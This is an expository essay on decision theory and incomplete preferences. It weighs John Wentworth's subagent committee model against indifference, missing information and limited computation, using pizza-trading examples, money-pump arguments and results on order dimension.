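# Why an agent may fail to rank its options: indifference, missing information and limited computation as alternatives to subagents

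## Unranked options and what expected-utility theory promises

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that compares options and chooses among them, such as a person, a firm or a program. In the standard form of decision theory, expected-utility theory, a rational agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest utility on average. The theory assumes that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. Some agents do neither for some pairs, and economists and philosophers call their preferences incomplete.

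Suppose an agent has a pepperoni pizza and refuses to trade it for a mushroom pizza. On another day, the same agent has the mushroom pizza and refuses to trade it for the pepperoni. This example comes from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay on how to model such agents. Neither refusal is odd on its own, but if refusing a trade always meant preferring what one has, this agent would prefer each pizza to the other.

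Several explanations would produce the same two refusals to trade. The agent may not care which pizza it has, and so see no reason to trade. It may suspect that one would suit it better but not know which. It may have every fact it needs but not yet have worked out the answer. Wentworth suggests that the agent contains a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change.

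### Ties, gaps and completions

Most of the definitions start from one relation, "at least as good as". *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), a draft that the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok circulated under the pseudonym Manolo, requires only that this relation be reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that every option is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A relation with these two properties is called a preorder.

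An agent strictly prefers X to Y, or ranks X above Y, when X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. It is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other. There is a gap between them when neither is at least as good as the other.

Wentworth's agent compares four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It ranks either single topping above plain cheese, and both toppings above either one alone. This covers five of the six possible pairs, but the agent doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent consider at least one to be at least as good as the other.

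A completion of a preorder is a complete order that keeps every ranking the agent already has and ranks or ties every pair the agent left unranked. The pizza order has exactly three completions. One puts pepperoni above mushroom, one puts mushroom above pepperoni, and one ties them.

That last completion differs from the order the agent started from, because a tie is a ranking. An indifferent agent judges the two pizzas equally good, while an agent with a gap has no judgment about how they compare. If we add a dollar to the pepperoni pizza, we get a sweetening, a version of an option that is better in one respect and otherwise the same. If pepperoni and mushroom tie, then pepperoni plus a dollar, being better than pepperoni, must by transitivity also be better than mushroom. If there is a gap between them, this does not follow, and the agent may still be unable to rank the sweetened pepperoni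 against the mushroom. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) identifies a gap by the fact that at least some small improvements or worsenings leave the pair unranked.

An observer who sees only a single choice between the two pizzas cannot tell a tie from a gap, since both appear as the lack of a strict preference. Gustafsson pointed out that if all the ties in an agent that fits expected-utility theory were replaced with gaps, the new agent would be no easier to exploit than the old one, and the two would be equivalent for practical purposes. The economist Truman Bewley wrote in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, that choice behavior cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability.

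How much this matters depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that if preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, because an agent facing two options must end up with one of them. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, completeness is much less obvious. The encyclopedia's example is a comparison between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many people, if forced to choose, would not take their choice to express a ranking. Even an observer who relies only on choices can learn more from several choices than from one. An agent that keeps its pepperoni when offered mushroom plus a dollar, and keeps its mushroom when offered pepperoni plus a dollar, does not behave as though the two were tied.

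### Choosing when no option is best

An agent that doesn't rank all its options against each other still has to choose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argued that much writing on choice sets the wrong target for it. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no option on the menu is better. Every best option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be best if the ranking is incomplete.

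With all four pizzas on offer, the one with both toppings is best. Without it, pepperoni and mushroom are both maximal, but neither is best. Sen's own example is Ashraf, who is working against a terrorist group and can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, in which nobody would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Even after reasoning as far as he can, he may be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank both above many alternatives, such as letting all of Iraq be destroyed, and he can sensibly choose either one. Insisting that he first find a best option would repeat the mistake of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better.

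Sen also distinguished gaps in a ranking that remain after all the reasoning is done from tentative gaps, which arise because the agent lacks information or has not finished reflecting. An agent with a tentative gap may be able to rank the options once it has learned or thought more. Buridan's ass, for example, could not choose between two haystacks that were probably different sizes.

The rule "choose something maximal" allows both pepperoni and mushroom, so it does not explain why the agent should keep whichever it has. The usual addition is the status quo rule, under which the agent trades only for an option it ranks above the one it holds. Bewley calls this the inertia assumption. He describes it as "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and grants that it would be equally rational to move to an option one cannot rank against one's present position.

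An agent that follows the rule will also refuse to trade between tied options, since neither ranks above the other. Wentworth sets indifference aside because he takes an indifferent agent to be one that swaps back and forth whenever swapping is free. But an indifferent agent could also refuse to swap, so the two refusals alone do not rule out a tie.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The central result of expected-utility theory goes back to a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Let A, B and C be any lotteries, including those that give one outcome for certain. The theorem has four axioms:

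1. Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a p chance of A (and otherwise C) to a p chance of B (and otherwise C), whatever C may be and for every p above zero.

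An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For a lottery L that gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveler who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose the traveler is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility is 4.

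The whole measurement depends on that one tie. A traveler with gaps in their ranking might prefer Bangkok to the lottery when the chance of Cardiff is below 60%, prefer the lottery when the chance is over 90%, and have no ranking in between. No single number for Bangkok then captures the traveler's preferences. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) measure the incompleteness of an agent's tastes at a given lottery over sums of money by the length of the range of guaranteed sums that the agent cannot rank against it.

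The theorem assumes completeness, which does not follow from the other three axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this assumption. In a passage quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017), they ask the reader to accept, "for the moment", an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". Elsewhere, in a remark that Karni and Vierø use as their epigraph, they conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which of two things he prefers nor call them equally desirable. The game theorist Robert Aumann went further in 1962, calling completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He considered it inaccurate as a description of real life, like other axioms, but also hard to accept even as an ideal, unlike the others.

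Karni and Vierø illustrate Aumann's complaint with a medical case. One treatment offers twenty more years at 70% quality of life, and another offers fifteen at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who could not choose between them would not be making an arithmetical error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists settle for a weaker requirement, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It allows preferences to have gaps, provided that the gaps can be filled without breaking any of the other requirements of rationality.

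Manolo proved that, even without completeness, a preorder over lotteries corresponds to a set of utility functions if it satisfies independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, given a technical condition on the prizes. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. This is the committee model if each function is treated as a member with a veto. One can also reduce the set to a single function that preserves every ranking the agent has, but this function adds rankings the agent lacks. Wentworth does this for the pizzas by assigning 0 to plain cheese, 1 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 3 to both toppings, though swapping the values for pepperoni and mushroom would have worked equally well. Maximizing such a function yields a maximal option, but the function's values don't show that the agent's ranking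 had gaps.

### Three coherence guarantees

The theorem contains nothing about trading, losing money or being exploited. Those ideas come from a separate family of arguments, often called coherence arguments, whose general drift is that an agent which does not maximize expected utility will somehow harm itself by its own lights. It is worth being fussy about what exactly these arguments offer, because there are three guarantees in play:

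- No sure loss. The agent never makes a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off than an outcome it could have kept for free. A series of that sort is a money pump.
- No dominated plan. The agent never follows a course of action whose result it ranks below the result of another course that was available.
- One utility function. All the agent's choices fit the maximization of a single expected utility.

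An agent can leave some options unranked without being vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with something it ranks below what it started with. Suppose an agent ranks neither pepperoni nor mushroom pizza above the other, and still doesn't when a dollar is added to the mushroom. It follows the status quo rule, so it trades only for something it ranks above what it has, and it won't give up pepperoni even for mushroom plus a dollar. Because its rankings are transitive, whatever it ends up with after a series of trades ranks above everything it held earlier, so it can't be pumped.

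No utility function fits the agent's choices. It kept pepperoni when offered mushroom plus a dollar, so u(pepperoni) is at least u(mushroom plus a dollar). More money is better, so u(mushroom plus a dollar) is greater than u(mushroom). And it kept mushroom when offered pepperoni, so u(mushroom) is at least u(pepperoni). Together, these would make u(pepperoni) greater than itself. Without the dollar, the agent's refusals would fit a function that gives both pizzas the same number.

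Wentworth's large-scale example is a financial market, which he considers about as hard to exploit as anything gets. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he recalls that he came to the subject by asking what utility function the world's markets might have, and concluded that a market of utility-maximizing traders does not have one. The trades that the market as a whole will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on the trades they have already made.

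The second guarantee is stronger than the first. Suppose a vendor will swap the agent's pepperoni for mushroom, and will then swap mushroom for pepperoni plus a dollar. An agent that applies the status quo rule to one offer at a time turns down the first trade. It loses nothing, which satisfies the first guarantee, but it misses a free dollar, which violates the second. The characters in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) disagree about how much this matters. J holds that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources but puts no comparable pressure on path-dependent preferences. N answers that sufficiently capable AI systems will not pass up free valuables either. J is defending the first guarantee and N the second, which need separate evidence.

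### Myopia and foresight

Whether these guarantees hold for an agent also depends on how far ahead it looks. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. An agent with foresight predicts what it would choose at the last decision, uses that prediction to settle the decision before it, and works backward in this way to the present. Gustafsson distinguishes both from naive choice, in which the agent starts on the available plan it likes most without asking whether it will stick to it. For example, a naive Ulysses would approach the sirens unbound, expecting to sail on, while a Ulysses with foresight would predict that he would give in to them and have the crew tie him to the mast.

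The second guarantee can fail for a myopic agent, even one with a valid utility function. For example, an agent might assign a utility of 1 to mushroom pizza, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to a pizza with both toppings. If it has pepperoni and can only get both toppings by first trading for mushroom, it will keep the pepperoni because the first trade would lower its utility.

Gustafsson uses an example to show how foresight can keep an agent with cyclic preferences from losing money. The agent takes its coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. It cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when it cannot taste a difference it prefers less sugar, so it prefers one lump to two and two to three. But it can taste the difference between one and three, and there it prefers three. The agent starts with one lump. If it is myopic, it trades to three, then to two, and then pays a little to get back to one.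 If it looks ahead, it sees that it would pay at the last step, so accepting the second trade would leave it with one lump and less money. It prefers three lumps to that, so it accepts the first trade and refuses the second.

The exploiter can defeat this escape by rearranging the offers. The agent must now first decide whether to pay to keep its one lump. If it declines, it is offered two lumps, and if it declines those, it is offered three. Looking ahead, the agent sees that it would accept three lumps at the last step, and would therefore accept two at the middle step. Its first choice is therefore between one lump with slightly less money and two lumps. It prefers the one lump, so it pays to keep a lump it could have kept for free.

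An agent that plans by working backward has to predict its choice at every later step. Strict preferences determine that choice. A tie causes no problem, because the agent ends up equally well off whichever option it takes. But if the agent can't rank two later options, it may have no idea which one it will take, and it doesn't value them equally. It then has no basis for the earlier decision unless it also has a rule for choosing between unranked options, such as the status quo rule.

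## The committee model and what it does not show

The committee model includes a rule for unranked options. Any member can veto a change, so when the members disagree, the agent keeps what it has. Wentworth's pizza eater could be a committee of two, one of whom cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Suppose each gives a pizza a utility of 1 if it has their topping and 0 if it doesn't. Swapping plain cheese for pepperoni helps the first member and makes no difference to the second, so neither objects. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom takes the first member from 1 to 0, so the first member vetoes it. The second member vetoes the reverse swap for the same reason. The committee therefore ranks the same five pairs of pizzas as the agent and, like the agent, leaves pepperoni and mushroom unranked.

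### Building a committee from an order

Wentworth's larger claim is that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. If the agent doesn't rank two options X and Y, adding "X above Y" to its order can't create a cycle. A cycle would need a chain of existing rankings that put Y above X, and by transitivity the agent would then already have ranked the pair. All the options can now be lined up from worse to better by repeatedly removing one that has no remaining option ranked below it. Each option's place in the line is its utility for one member of the committee. Doing the same with "Y above X" gives a second member.

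Once every gap has supplied two members, the committee is finished. All its members share every ranking the agent started with, and across every gap at least one member objects to a move in either direction. (Tied options share a place in every line.)

For the pizzas, the procedure produces two members. One assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 3 to both toppings, and the other swaps the values for pepperoni and mushroom. Unlike the original pepperoni lover and mushroom lover, each of these members likes both toppings, and they disagree only about which is better. But the two committees approve and veto exactly the same trades, so nobody could tell from the agent's trades which committee it contained, or whether it contained one at all.

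Wentworth also removes some apparent cycles by including the agent's past in the description of its options. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different options. The traveler can't move directly from one to the other, so the preference order can leave them unranked. This makes the model very flexible. Even a system that trades in circles until an alarm stops it on the second lap has acyclic preferences if the description includes the alarm's state.

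### Order dimension

The construction usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number needed is the order's dimension, which Dushnik and Miller introduced in 1941. A complete order has dimension 1. The pizza order has dimension 2, because a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or treat them as tied.

Adding olives as a third topping makes eight possible pizzas. Suppose the agent ranks one pizza above another only if the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more. Three committee members, one for each topping, are enough to produce this ranking, but two are not. The agent doesn't rank a pizza with only olives against one with pepperoni and mushroom, so some member must prefer the olives. Otherwise the committee would approve a swap to pepperoni and mushroom. Likewise, some member must prefer pepperoni alone to mushroom and olives, and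 some member must prefer mushroom alone to pepperoni and olives.

No member can hold two of these preferences. Suppose one preferred olives alone to pepperoni and mushroom, and also preferred pepperoni alone to mushroom and olives. No member objects to an extra topping, so this member finds pepperoni and mushroom at least as good as pepperoni alone, and mushroom and olives at least as good as olives alone. Following the chain round,

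olives > pepperoni and mushroom ≥ pepperoni > mushroom and olives ≥ olives,

which puts olives above themselves. The committee therefore needs three members. The argument works for any number of toppings, and it agrees with the general result that Dürrschnabel, Hodor and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Dimension of Posets*, cite: the order on all subsets of n things has dimension exactly n. Twenty toppings make more than a million pizzas but call for only twenty members.

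Most orders are not this tidy, and no fast method is known for checking even whether three members are enough for a large order. With infinitely many options, some complete orders have no utility function. For example, an agent might compare pizzas by size and look at the price only when two sizes are exactly equal. Its order has dimension 1, but if sizes and prices can vary continuously, no utility function fits it. No countable list of functions does either, because a suitably weighted sum of them would itself be a utility function for the order. *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) notes that an order with finite dimension can need uncountably many utility functions.

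### Committees that vote on lotteries

When every option is certain, only the order of a member's utilities matters, but with lotteries their sizes matter too. The two members both assign 0 to plain cheese and 3 to the pizza with both toppings, while one assigns 1 to pepperoni and 2 to mushroom and the other swaps those numbers. A coin flip between plain cheese and both toppings is worth 1.5 to each member, as is a coin flip between pepperoni and mushroom, so the committee ranks the two gambles equally. If both members raise their utility for the pizza with both toppings from 3 to 4, the first gamble is worth 2 and the committee prefers it, although neither member's ranking of the pizzas has changed.

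Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents with gaps. In the form that Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, gives it, the aim is to find one function u such that, for any lotteries p and q:

- if the agent prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility;
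- if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then their expected utilities are equal.

These conditions hold in only one direction, so maximizing u finds one lottery the agent could reasonably choose but not the others it could reasonably choose.

The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok replaces u with a set of functions, U, and its condition is both necessary and sufficient. They also proved that the set is unique "in a well-defined sense", but this uniqueness doesn't identify its members. If two members approve a trade, a third whose utilities are an average of theirs will too, so adding the third doesn't change the agent's preferences. A committee of two can therefore represent the same agent as a committee of two thousand. The preferences do determine the full collection of utility functions that would never object to a change the agent considers at least as good.

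Evren points out that U may have to be infinite even when there are only finitely many prizes. With four prizes, three probabilities fix a lottery (the fourth is whatever remains), so a change from one lottery to another is a direction in three-dimensional space. Independence ensures that the agent welcomes the same directions wherever it starts, and these directions form a cone. Each member approves the directions on one side of a plane, and the agent welcomes only those that every member approves. Finitely many members can only produce a cone with flat sides, so a round cone requires infinitely many.

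Economists who use these theorems disagree about who the committee members are supposed to be, and mostly don't need to agree. Evren compares Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's agent to a coalition of separate people who act only when none of them would lose. Evren's own theorem makes a different assumption about continuity, and its functions are more like several selves, any one of which might make the choice. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from a finite record of trades which assumption holds. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) lists other sources of incomplete preferences, including uncertainty about one's own tastes and a planner's partial knowledge of what people want.

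### Atticus and the forgone two dollars

Most of the argument has been about an example agent called Atticus, a committee of two. One member prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A. Atticus holds A. A vendor offers to swap A for B plus $1, and will then swap B for A plus another $1. Accepting both offers would leave Atticus with A and $2.

To veto, each member must value its favorite option above the other by more than the dollar on offer. Suppose each values its favorite at $10 and the other option at nothing.

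| Atticus holds | Value to the first member | Value to the second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $0 |
| B + $1 | $1 | $11 |
| A + $2 | $12 | $2 |

The first member vetoes the first trade, which would take it from $10 to $1. If Atticus held B and a dollar, the second member would veto the second trade, which would take it from $11 to $2. Yet both members would rather have the last row than the first, so Atticus has avoided a sure loss but followed a dominated plan, passing up $2.

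Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. The first member can see that the second would veto the return trade and leave Atticus holding B, so it still refuses to start. The second member would have to give up that veto in advance, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members would sign such contracts.

### What follows from the order, and what from the veto

Critics of this reasoning object that an agent can have a preorder without containing subagents. It might be indifferent, lack information or have too little computing power, and such an agent could consistently take both of the vendor's offers. Defenders reply that the committee was meant to describe the agent's behavior, not its internal structure. An agent that leaves pairs of options unranked because it hasn't worked out how they compare still has a preorder, and a committee can represent it.

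The critics accept this, but say it doesn't support the conclusion about the $2, because a thing need not have every property of a model that can represent it. Astronomers can model the Earth as a point, for example, even though the Earth has weather and a point doesn't.

That is logically correct, but indifference is a poor example of it. If Atticus had ranked A and B as a tie, it would have ranked B plus $1 above A and taken both trades. Its order would also have been complete, and the model would correctly represent it as a committee of one that accepts the same trades. An observer who saw this agent decline an even swap would be wrong to conclude that its order had a gap. A fair test has to keep Atticus's order unchanged, with A plus $2 above A and B plus $1 unranked against either, and change only how the agent acts on it.

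An agent with that order might compare whole plans instead of single trades. The possible results are A, B plus $1, and A plus $2. It can rule out A, since A plus $2 is better. It may then decide to take both offers and carry out that plan. Another agent with the same order might accept any trade that isn't for something worse. It also collects the $2, but a vendor can then take the money back by offering B in exchange for A plus $2, and then A in exchange for B. The agent ranks neither pair, so it accepts both trades and ends up with only A.

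The preorder alone supports only the prediction that an agent choosing directly between A and A plus $2 won't pick A. Immunity to money pumps also requires some restraint about unranked trades, such as the status quo rule. The loss of the $2 depends on applying that restraint to one offer at a time, so the critics are right that a preorder by itself doesn't imply the loss. None of this requires committee members, since a single agent with the same gaps and the status quo rule would refuse the same trades as Atticus.

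Having several members would also not be enough without the veto. Suppose three people vote by majority on pepperoni, mushroom and olives. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers mushroom, then olives, then pepperoni, and the third prefers olives, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats olives, and olives beat pepperoni, each by two votes to one. A vendor could charge this committee a small fee for each swap until it was back to the topping it started with. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a representation by coalitions for preferences that needn't be transitive, which suggests that little follows from being able to describe an agent as a group.

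Whether the internal parties are real matters for other predictions. If Atticus were two business partners, the vendor could buy the first one's consent to the first trade with a private payment of a little over $9. If one partner left, the other would start accepting trades that the firm used to refuse. A financial market does contain real parties, since its traders exist and can each refuse a deal. Wentworth suspects that people do too. He would bet that an AI able to work out the preferences in a complete scan of a human brain would find several optimizers negotiating with each other, not just one. This is a bet about how the brain works, and we can't work out its odds from the mathematics.

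The committee model can also describe an agent as having subagents when it has none. An agent might have a single utility function that gives a small pizza 0, a medium 1 and a large 2, and trade only when it gains more than 1. It will trade a small for a large, but it will never trade for a medium or give one up. The smallest committee that fits these trades has two members. One ranks the pizzas medium, large, small, and the other ranks them large, small, medium. Neither ranking matches the agent's own, which is large, medium, small. No two-member committee that fits these trades can include the agent's own ranking, because the other member would need circular preferences, with small over medium, medium over large, and large over small.

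Defenders of the committee model argue that efficient agents would tend to evolve as literal committees. A vetoing committee never trades in circles, no matter how its members change, while they suggest that a random change to most other designs would soon create a cycle. Evolution could therefore improve a committee in small steps without making it exploitable along the way. This gives some reason to expect committees rather than agents that store each pairwise preference separately. But the pizza trader with one utility function and a minimum gain can't trade in circles either, whatever numbers evolution gives it.

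### How large a committee can be

If the members are supposed to be real parts of an agent, their number matters. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of things in it. An order whose dimension grew faster than the logarithm of the number of states would eventually need more members than there are things in the world. The topping order needs one member per topping, so it just avoids this.

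Dürrschnabel and colleagues cite a proof by Erdős, Kierstead and Trotter that almost all orders on n options have a dimension close to n/4 when n is large, which means that a committee needs about that many members to represent one. A committee that large takes more space to describe than a table of how every pair compares. The table takes about n² bits, while a committee of d members takes about d × n × log₂n. With a million options and nearly 250,000 members, the committee takes several times as much space as the table.

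A committee needs slightly fewer votes per option if its members can skip the options they don't know about. Dürrschnabel and colleagues study collections of partial rankings, which amount to such committees, and count how many members rank the average option. For n toppings, this average need be no more than 2n/3 + 1/3, compared with n when every member ranks every topping. But for random orders with two levels of options, it still grows in proportion to n/log n.

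Results about almost all orders, though, should not worry us much, because few real agents are likely to have preferences like a typical random order. Gao and Kumar (2025), in *The dimension of sparse and co-sparse random graph orders*, recall Kleitman and Rothschild's result that a random order on n options almost certainly has exactly three layers, with only about three-eighths of the pairs ranked. An agent with such preferences could never improve its position more than twice in a row, however many options it had.

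Another way to generate an order is to line up n options, rank the later one above the earlier in each pair with probability p, and add whatever rankings transitivity requires. Gao and Kumar quote bounds by Bollobás and Brightwell that put the dimension roughly between √(log₂n) and 1.15 times that when p = 1/2. If ten thousand yes-or-no facts describe each option, about 100 to 115 members would be enough. With 10⁵⁰ facts, about one for each atom in the Earth, the committee would need around 10²⁵ members, far more than the number of neurons in a brain, but no person compares states of the world in that much detail.

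How well a committee describes an agent depends on why the agent has gaps in its preferences. If an agent cares about saving lives and about beauty, and won't trade one for the other, a committee of two is enough to represent it, even if it has thousands of options and ranks no two of them. An agent that has never made most of its comparisons may have gaps with no such pattern, and a list of the comparisons it has made could describe it better than any committee.

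## Indifference: exact ties and differences too small to notice

The simplest reason for an agent to refuse to trade either of two options for the other is that it finds them equally good. A single utility function can represent this by giving both options the same number, so there is no need to posit subagents. Wentworth's first pizza eater could be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. They are the only pair it leaves unranked, so a function that gives plain cheese 0, each single topping 1 and both toppings 2 matches all its strict preferences.

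Treating missing preferences as ties also fails for John and David in *Why Not Subagents?*, who share one pizza and will swap it only for a pizza they both prefer. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Jointly, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. If every missing preference were a tie, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utilities, even though both people prefer pepperoni.

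### When every missing preference can be a tie

Ties fail to explain missing preferences only in cases like the anchovy one. Suppose an agent's strict preferences over a finite set of options are transitive. Ties can explain all its missing preferences exactly when "no strict preference" is transitive too. That is, if the agent has no strict preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, it has none between X and Z. *Why Not Subagents?* calls a violation "strong incompleteness", where the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them.

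Ties require "no strict preference" to be transitive, since two numbers that both equal a third must equal each other. This condition is also enough. If we put two options in the same group whenever the agent has no strict preference between them, transitivity ensures that the groups don't overlap, and the agent ranks any two options from different groups.

Suppose the agent ranks X above Y, which is in another group, and X′ is another member of X's group. The agent must rank X′ either above or below Y. If it ranked X′ below Y, it would also have to rank X′ below X, but it has no preference between those two. So it must rank X′ above Y. The same reasoning applies to the other members of Y's group, so everything in X's group ranks above everything in Y's. The groups therefore form a line from worst to best, and a group's place in the line can serve as the utility of its members.

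With infinitely many options, the groups are still ranked in order, but there may be no way to assign them numbers that match that order. This is the case for the agent that compares pizzas by size and looks at price only when the sizes are equal. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, cites a theorem of Georg Cantor's showing that such numbers always exist when the set of options is countable.

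### The sweetening test

If A and B tie, transitivity requires the agent to prefer any improved version of A, however small the improvement, to B, just as it required the agent to prefer pepperoni plus a dollar to mushroom. Adding a little money to one option is often enough to expose a violation of this requirement.

An agent that doesn't rank A+ above B therefore wasn't indifferent between A and B. But an agent that does rank A+ above B may still have a gap between A and B, because a large enough sweetening can produce a preference despite the gap. Each member of the Atticus committee values their favorite at $10 more than the other option. Atticus would swap A for B plus $15, which benefits both members, but not for B plus $1. An observer who offered only the $15 would have no reason to suspect a gap.

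Philosophers use the test to argue that some things are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the Small-Improvement Argument. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 described a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The argument has three premises:

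1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, with somewhat higher pay for example, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

If the original careers were equally good, then by the second premise the improved legal career would be better than the musical one. This contradicts the third premise, so the original careers aren't equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

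The second premise is hard to dispute, because whoever makes the argument chooses the improvement. The argument depends mostly on the third, which appeals to the thought that a slightly higher salary would not usually settle the question for a person torn between law and music. The first premise has drawn more objections. One career may be better without anybody knowing it, or the word "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that on this second view it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, whereas the first premise requires it to be false.

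The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out genuine gaps in value. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to it. Others hold that, by the logic of comparative words, one of any two things must be at least as good as the other. Even if they are right about the word "good", an agent could still lack a preference between the two.

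Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds between such options, but argues that they can still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang maintains that when two things are very different, a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Since Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, she concludes that he is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

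The principle behind this argument is open to doubt. Atticus ranks B plus $10.01 above A but doesn't rank B plus $9.99 against A, so a difference of two cents is enough to create a gap. Even if two options are on a par, they aren't tied, because they fail the sweetening test just as unranked options do. Neither is at least as good as the other, so they count as a gap in the sense that matters for trading.

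An older version of the argument is about preferences instead of values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce presented a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Its premises describe what someone prefers, so it doesn't matter whether one career is in fact better. If the person prefers neither career to the other, prefers the improved legal career to the original, and doesn't prefer the improved legal career to music, then the person isn't indifferent between the original legal career and music.

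### Indifference and harmless trades

Michael Mandler's *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009) starts from an agent's strict preferences alone and shows that a series of trades can distinguish ties from gaps in the agent's preferences, though no single choice can. Swapping tied options never leads to an inferior outcome, while swapping options separated by a gap sometimes does.

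Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, defines two options as indifferent if exactly the same options rank above each of them and exactly the same options rank below each. Equivalently, two options are indifferent if swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. A series of trades is harmful if it leaves the agent with something it ranks below what it started with.

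Suppose that the options better than A are exactly those better than B, and likewise for the worse options. Then swapping A for B never causes a loss that the other trades in a series would not have caused. If the agent makes the swap at the end of the series, it finishes with something worse than it started with only if A was already worse than the starting option. If it makes the swap first, it finishes with something worse than A only if the final option was already worse than B.

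Suppose that some option Z ranks above A but not above B. B can't rank above Z, because it would then rank above A too, and we are assuming that the agent doesn't rank A against B. So the agent doesn't rank Z against B either, and trading Z for B doesn't move it to anything worse. But if it then trades B for A, it has gone from Z to A, which is worse. The vendor who took back the $2 by offering B and then A used this series of trades, with A plus $2 as Z. A similar series leaves the agent worse off if some option ranks below A but not below B.

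By this definition, pepperoni and mushroom are tied for Wentworth's first pizza eater, because the pizza with both toppings is better than either and plain cheese is worse than either. If those four pizzas are the only options there will ever be, the agent behaves the same whether we call the missing preference a tie or a gap. The distinction affects its behavior only when the menu includes something like pepperoni plus a dollar.

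Mandler also claims, more boldly, that true indifference nearly disappears once we allow for gaps. The *Introduction* to the 2025 book that contains the chapter gives the example of two people choosing a movie, who each claim to be indifferent and tell the other to choose. In the textbook model of a consumer, this conversation should almost never happen. The bundles of two goods that tie with a given bundle form a thin curve, and a second bundle picked at random will almost certainly miss it. Since people often fail to find a preference, Mandler concludes that the reason is usually a gap. A gap takes up a region instead of a curve, so it persists when either option changes slightly.

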